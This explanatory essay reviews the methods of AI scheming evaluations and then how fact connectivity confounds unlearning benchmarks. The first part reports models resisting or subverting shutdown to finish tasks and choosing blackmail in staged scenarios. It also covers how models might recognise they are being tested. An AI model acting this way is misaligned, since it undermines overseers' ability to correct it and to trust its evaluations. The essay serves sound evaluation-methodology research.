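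In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise this kind of research by comparing studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unintentionally prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming studies also rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, don't specify what would count as scheming, and describe models' behaviour in exaggerated terms.

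They note that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

Researchers who run these tests often make a narrower claim than their critics attack. Anthropic described its scenarios as artificial stress tests and said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The researchers who built a scenario about insider trading called their result an "existence proof" and said it didn't show how likely the behaviour was in practice. These caveats are a reasonable defence of the experiments, but they don't justify headlines that treat the results as a forecast.

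Contrived scenarios are also more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a behavior occurs. Jose and Stastny gave the same staged scenarios to models that had learned to cheat and to models trained on a version of the coding problems where cheating was impossible. If both groups face the same pressure, the pressure alone can't explain why one behaves worse. The difference might still be larger or smaller in a real company.

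A model's behaviour in a staged scenario could have at least three explanations: it recognises the test, its instructions are ambiguous, or the scenario offers few other options.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations well, but this doesn't show that a model can recognise when it is being tested itself. They compare such a model to an image classifier that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones but can't detect where its own computer is. The ability could still matter, because a model that can recognise a test in a transcript has at least some of the information it would need to recognise that it is being tested.

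A scenario with few details may be easy to recognise as a test when most of them point to the same action. Suppose a model starts out thinking there is a 10% probability that it is in a test. It then notices details that are each three times as likely in a test as in real work, such as learning a colleague's secret just when it would be useful. If the details are independent, one raises the probability to 25%, two to 50%, and five to 96%. Adding routine emails lowers the probability only if such emails are more common in real work than in tests.

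*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models on scenarios that people rated 4.10 out of 5 for realism on average. Such ratings don't directly measure whether staged scenarios give the same results as real ones, because a person may find each scenario plausible without noticing a pattern that a model has learned from text about many similar tests.

It's also hard to tell whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Researchers could compare runs where the model writes that the scenario is real with runs where it writes that it is staged. But the model may choose an action first and justify it afterwards, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Changing the model's belief would give better evidence. Sutradhar and Roger tried this in some of the agentic misalignment scenarios by putting statements about the situation in their special tag. In these early experiments,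 the tag didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt or editing the scenario. They suggest that small models often already act as if they believe such prompts. They also don't claim that the tag changed the model's beliefs about its own situation, since the model may just have gone along with the statements.

### Unclear instructions

A dispute over shutdown experiments shows that ambiguity is easier to test. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could continue.

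Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in this setting and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt gave priority to allowing it. This makes a general drive for self-preservation a less likely explanation for Gemini's behaviour.

The original study, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, had also varied the instructions. One prompt included a request to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. A stronger one used the words "YOU MUST", and the strongest also gave this instruction priority over all others. Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

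*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extended the experiments to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. How often this happened varied a lot between models and depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. But models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising if models resisted only because they were unsure which instruction took priority, since developers generally train them to give the system prompt more weight.

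If a clear instruction stops a behaviour, that doesn't prove ambiguity caused the behaviour. A strong instruction might also suppress a real tendency towards self-preservation. Even if the model avoided shutdown only to finish its maths problems, it still worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing and acted to prevent that. The same reasoning could be dangerous with a more important task. A developer could address it by setting clear priorities, but that might not work on a model that tries to preserve itself for other reasons.

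Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing alarming scenarios with harmless ones that have the same structure. For example, a tester could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If the model switches between desserts as often as it switches between finishing a task and allowing shutdown, conflicting instructions may explain both results. If it resists shutdown much more often than it resists changing desserts, the conflict alone doesn't explain the resistance to shutdown.

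### Few other options

A model told to achieve a goal at all costs may choose blackmail because nothing else in the scenario would work. To test this, researchers could add a harmless option, such as a manager who can reconsider the decision. If the model contacts the manager instead, its earlier behaviour depended heavily on the lack of alternatives. If it still chooses blackmail, the result is more worrying.

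Each explanation calls for a different experiment:

| Possible explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a test | Clues that the situation is a test | Behaviour changes when the instructions and options stay the same |
| The instructions are ambiguous | Which instruction takes priority | The harmful behaviour stops when the priority is clear |
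| The model has few other options | Number of harmless ways to reach the goal | The model uses a harmless option when one is available |

These changes are hard to keep separate. A sentence that gives shutdown priority also draws attention to shutdown, which may reveal the purpose of the test. A manager who can help gives the model another option but also makes the fictional company more realistic. Researchers could separate these two effects by also testing a version with a similar manager who has no power over the decision. If blackmail falls only when the manager has that power, the extra option is a better explanation than the extra realism.

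## How can the effect of density be separated from other differences?

Suppose an unlearning method works on invented biographies but fails on facts from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia facts probably have more supporting paths, but they also differ from the biographies in other ways that could explain the failure.

| What else changes | How it can affect the result | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
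| Number of facts | A model memorises a fact less well among more text | Use equal numbers of basic facts and targets |
| How often each fact appears | Frequent facts are harder to remove | State every fact equally often |
| Pretraining or fine-tuning | Fine-tuned facts tend to disappear faster | Teach all the facts in the same stage |
| Form of the questions | A model may fail one kind of question but answer another | Use the same question templates |
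| Model size | Larger models can retain and infer more | Use one model, then repeat at other sizes |
| Tester's knowledge | Missing facts hide supporting paths | Start with a complete list |

Even when a fact appears equally often, how well a model memorises it depends on the total amount of training text and on when the fact appears. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. For the same number of repeats, models trained on the larger amount generally memorised the insertions less well. When the researchers inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it.

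In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how models unlearn pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. They made two image-and-text models unlearn real faces and landmarks known from pretraining, and invented ones the researchers had added by fine-tuning. When they used the unlearning method NPO with the same settings, performance on the invented subjects dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones fell much more slowly.

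They also derived a minimum cost, in lost knowledge of other things, for removing pretrained knowledge:

cost ≥ μγ² / 2K² − ε₀γ / K

Here γ is how far the score on the target must fall. K limits how fast that score changes as the weights move, so the weights must move at least γ/K. The constant μ sets a penalty that grows with the square of the distance moved, and ε₀ limits how much other knowledge can improve. If ε₀ is small enough, the net damage to other knowledge is always positive. For a fine-tuned fact it can be zero, because the developer can return to the weights from before fine-tuning.

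Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is a strong assumption. It represents the entanglement of pretrained facts, so the formula can't be used to show that entanglement makes those facts hard to remove. The experiment can't show this either, because the models learned about the real landmarks at a different stage and probably learned more related facts about them.

The form of the question can hide what a model still knows. After unlearning with RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a picture fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the question named the subject instead, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. Krishnan and colleagues saw a similar gap in tests of general ability, where unlearning could damage a model's written answers without lowering its multiple-choice scores.

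Even the learning rate can determine which method looks better. Chew and colleagues found that on another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly beat gradient ascent with a KL penalty when the learning rate was 0.00001 and clearly lost to it when the rate was 0.00005.

The effect of the facts' structure may also depend on model size. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) finds that larger models got better at inferring connections in grid-shaped graphs, but didn't improve as much on graphs made of separate chains. An effect of density found at one model size might therefore disappear at another.

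### Changing the connections and little else

The most direct test is to rewire a world by changing how its facts connect while keeping their number the same. For example, a world might have the rule that a child has family in any town where a parent lives. Wyatt's parents, Camila and Xavier, both live in Leeds, while Reid's parents, Richard and Ana, both live in York. Two paths support the conclusion that Wyatt has family in Leeds, one through each parent. If Xavier and Richard swap homes, only the path through Camila remains, and the smallest cut falls from two facts to one.

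After the swap, the world still has eight basic facts, and every person and town appears in them as often as before. It also still has four two-fact paths, because the number of paths through a parent is the number of facts leading to that parent times the number leading away, and the swap changes neither. But the four paths now support four different conclusions instead of two. The training text should state the same number of conclusions in both versions, since the ratio of inferred to basic facts can affect whether a model learns to infer.

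*Statistical measures of complexity applied to ecological networks* (2023) uses swaps like this one, along with a simpler procedure that moves one end of a link to a random place. The simpler procedure preserves only the total number of links, so in a world of facts it would also change how often each name appears. Such a change can distort the comparison. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), an artificial network wired like a brain lost its apparent advantage over random networks when every node in the random networks had the same number of links as in the original. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), another study of brain-like networks, warns that such comparisons can also change which links get which weights. It recommends assigning weights by the same rule in the original and rewired networks, and averaging results over at least 25 draws. For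 facts, the equivalent precaution would be to generate the training text for both versions in the same way.

If unlearning worked better in one version of the family than in the other, the arrangement of the facts would be the likely cause. The result wouldn't show whether the number of paths or the smallest cut mattered, because the swap changed both. The design also needs invented facts, since rewiring real ones makes them false. None of the unlearning experiments described so far used this design.

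To separate the smallest cut from the number of paths, a tester could give every target ten two-fact paths in each of two worlds. The smallest cut would be ten facts in the first world, where the paths share no facts, and one fact in the second, where they all share one. The second world needs nine fewer supporting facts, so the tester should add nine unrelated ones and balance how often each name appears. If unlearning succeeded equally often in both worlds, the smallest cut would seem to matter little once the number of paths is fixed. But ten equal paths are artificial, so the size of any effect might not carry over to ordinary facts.

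*Lethe* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from models trained on graphs instead of text. The more redundant a link was, the less its removal raised the model's error, with correlations of about −0.99. A single redundancy score can't show whether the number of alternative routes or the smallest cut was responsible.

Comparing facts within one world is easier with real text. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou et al., 2025) sorted facts in four subjects into broad, intermediate and specific levels, then edited and unlearned them in 13 models. Broader facts were harder to change. Unlearning often failed to spread beyond the target, whereas editing often spread too far. But broad facts probably appear more often than specific ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density.

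A better comparison would match each well-connected fact with a poorly connected one of the same relation type, with a similar number of repeats and similar confidence before unlearning. The retain sets should match too. *GONE* takes its retained facts from a different family of relations, so if the target is an award, someone's birthplace can be in the retain set but their other awards can't. Matching removes the differences that the tester measures, but real well-connected facts may still differ from poorly connected ones in ways that nobody measured.

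A tester can also cross density with noise by building four worlds: dense and clean, dense and noisy, sparse and clean, and sparse and noisy. If the earlier calculation holds, noise should weaken the support for a target much less in the dense worlds, where extra paths make up for doubtful facts. Comparing the four worlds would show whether real models follow this pattern, though only for the kind of noise tested. The tester should keep a complete list of facts throughout, because gaps in the list change the score without changing what the model learned.

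Tests of density also need to control for familiarity, because a tester who compares a real world with an invented one could mistake an effect of familiarity for an effect of density. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) wrote two sets of documents from the same 161,000 facts, keeping the connections the same but changing the names, so that Geoffrey Hinton in one set became Caleb Ardent in the other. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on multi-step questions with real names and nearly zero with invented ones. When the researchers supplied all the necessary documents, the gap disappeared or slightly reversed.

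### Behemoth's invented worlds

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) gives up almost all realism to gain control. It trains a model with 31 million parameters from scratch on invented facts written as number codes. In the basic world, each subject has six relationships, each with an object chosen at random from 400. The two other worlds add connections.

| World | Connection | Subjects | Effect of an edit on the connected fact |
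|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 120,000 | No connected fact |
| Correlated | One relationship determines another | 170,000 | Usually changed it too |
| Nested | Mary works at Acme and Acme is in Springfield, so Mary lives in Springfield | about 80,000 | Almost never changed it |

The researchers changed either one fact or ten, using full fine-tuning or LoRA. For single facts, they also tried ROME, which edits the weights that seem to store a fact. In another test, they tried to make the model forget a whole relationship by giving every subject the same object.

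In the simple world, changing one fact usually worked and did little damage, though ROME failed about 5% of the time. Making the model forget a relationship reduced accuracy on the remaining facts to 70–80%. This surprised the researchers, because the model could have learned to give one fixed answer for that relationship without changing its other answers.

The correlated world is a small test of deep unlearning, since anyone who knows the second relationship can work out the first. ROME always changed the target fact, but changed the connected fact only 90% of the time. Full fine-tuning made the model forget the first relationship almost completely but left the second nearly intact, so the unlearning was superficial. LoRA with smaller updates removed more of the second relationship. The choice of layers also made a large difference, so even in a fixed world, the effect on connected facts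 depends on the method and its settings.

The nested result is less clear. The training text stated where Mary lives as well as the two facts that imply it, so the model could memorise her home as a separate fact. The text had roughly one derived fact for every basic fact, a lower ratio than those at which other small models learned to infer quickly. The model could also hold a third fewer subjects than in the simple world, which suggests that it was storing the conclusions instead of deriving them.

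Comparing the three worlds doesn't isolate density, because they also differ in other ways. Iofinova and Alistarh chose the number of subjects to nearly fill the model's capacity, so the worlds differed in their number of subjects as well as their connections. In the correlated world, the two linked relationships also had only two possible objects instead of 400. Using the same number of subjects in every world would remove the first difference but leave more spare capacity in some worlds than in others. Running the experiment both ways would show whether this choice affects the results.

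*Behemoth* doesn't edit any real models, but it compares its results with earlier studies of them. Some of the patterns agree. For example, fine-tuning tends to change a fact without updating the facts connected to it. This agreement suggests that the failure isn't limited to number codes, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure would occur in a large model trained on ordinary text.

### When the ranking of methods flips

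The mix of facts in a test can decide which method scores higher, even if neither method changes. In this invented example, the score is forgetting multiplied by retention, and a fact counts as forgotten only if nobody can deduce it from the model's other answers. Method A removes only the target fact, so it does little damage, but the target can usually still be deduced. Method B also removes facts that support the target, which damages other knowledge.

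| Method | Forgetting, isolated facts | Forgetting, connected facts | Retention | Score, isolated facts | Score, connected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

If q is the share of connected facts in the test, A scores 0.93 − 0.83q and B scores 0.76 − 0.16q. The scores are equal when q is about 0.25. With 10% connected facts, A scores higher, 0.85 to 0.74. With 50%, B scores higher, 0.68 to 0.52. The crossover also depends on how the score is calculated. If it counted only forgetting, B would score higher whenever the test included any connected facts.

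*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains a real reversal. Applying the same kind of formula to its Llama 2 results gives AlphaEdit a higher score than gradient difference on real-world facts from pretraining (0.63 to 0.43), but a lower score on fine-tuned facts from Qiu and colleagues' invented contracts (0.24 to 0.60). On Mistral 7B, gradient difference scores higher on both sets. The two sets differ in subject, training stage and number of targets as well as in how their facts are connected, so density may not have caused the reversal.

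### What a score can support

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but only 53% gave evidence that their scores measured it, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample reviewed twice, so these percentages are approximate.

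*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check validity. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing give consistent results. For unlearning, methods that break more supporting paths should also do better against people who try to reconstruct the target. Discriminant validity means that a score doesn't simply track something other than what it is meant to measure. The forgetting score failed this check when the Gemma model got a perfect score by answering everything wrong.

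A high score on isolated facts supports the claim that a method removes or hides such facts. It doesn't support a claim about deep unlearning, because the test contains little from which anyone could deduce the targets. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that unlearning tests usually assume, without saying so, that the forget and retain sets are independent. An evaluation report should state whether that is true, along with:

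- the rules that determine what follows from what, and whether unlisted facts count as false or unknown
- the number of supporting paths and the smallest cut for each target, as well as the averages
- how many facts the training text contains, how often it states them, and when the model learned them
- how complete the tester's list of facts is
- the question forms, the model sizes and how the researchers chose each method's settings
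- separate results for isolated and connected facts, with margins of error

Nobody can count every path in real text, so a report on real facts could give the number found and describe the search. Similarly, Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers who use their checklist publish it as an appendix and explain each item they skip.

### Controlled or realistic worlds?

Controlled worlds are better for testing whether density has any effect. In real text, well-connected facts probably also appear more often, and their connections are hard to count. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), which uses generated facts, notes that its analysis would be hard to repeat on realistic data because complex questions and the facts behind them are difficult to collect.

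Researchers need realistic worlds to estimate how large the effect is in practice. Facts they add by fine-tuning may not be a good substitute. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) fitted a probe to text that a 70-million-parameter model had memorised in pretraining. The probe performed at or near chance on a string added by fine-tuning, which suggests the model stored the two differently.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues compromised by inserting texts into ordinary pretraining data and choosing at random how often to repeat each one, up to 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set. The researchers expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily, since other text discusses those books more. But the smaller models showed no noticeable difference and the larger ones only a slight one. This result bears only loosely on density and doesn't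 settle whether density matters for facts, because a model can memorise a passage word for word without any other text implying it.

The same approach could test density directly. Researchers could insert two versions of an invented family under different names, one with many paths to each target and one rewired to have few, then unlearn the same number of targets from each. Both versions could go into one model, so researchers would not need a second pretraining run. *Hubble* found little interference between different kinds of insertion, but they would need to check this again for two such similar families. If the targets with many paths were harder to unlearn deeply, neither the training stage nor the number of repeats could explain the difference.
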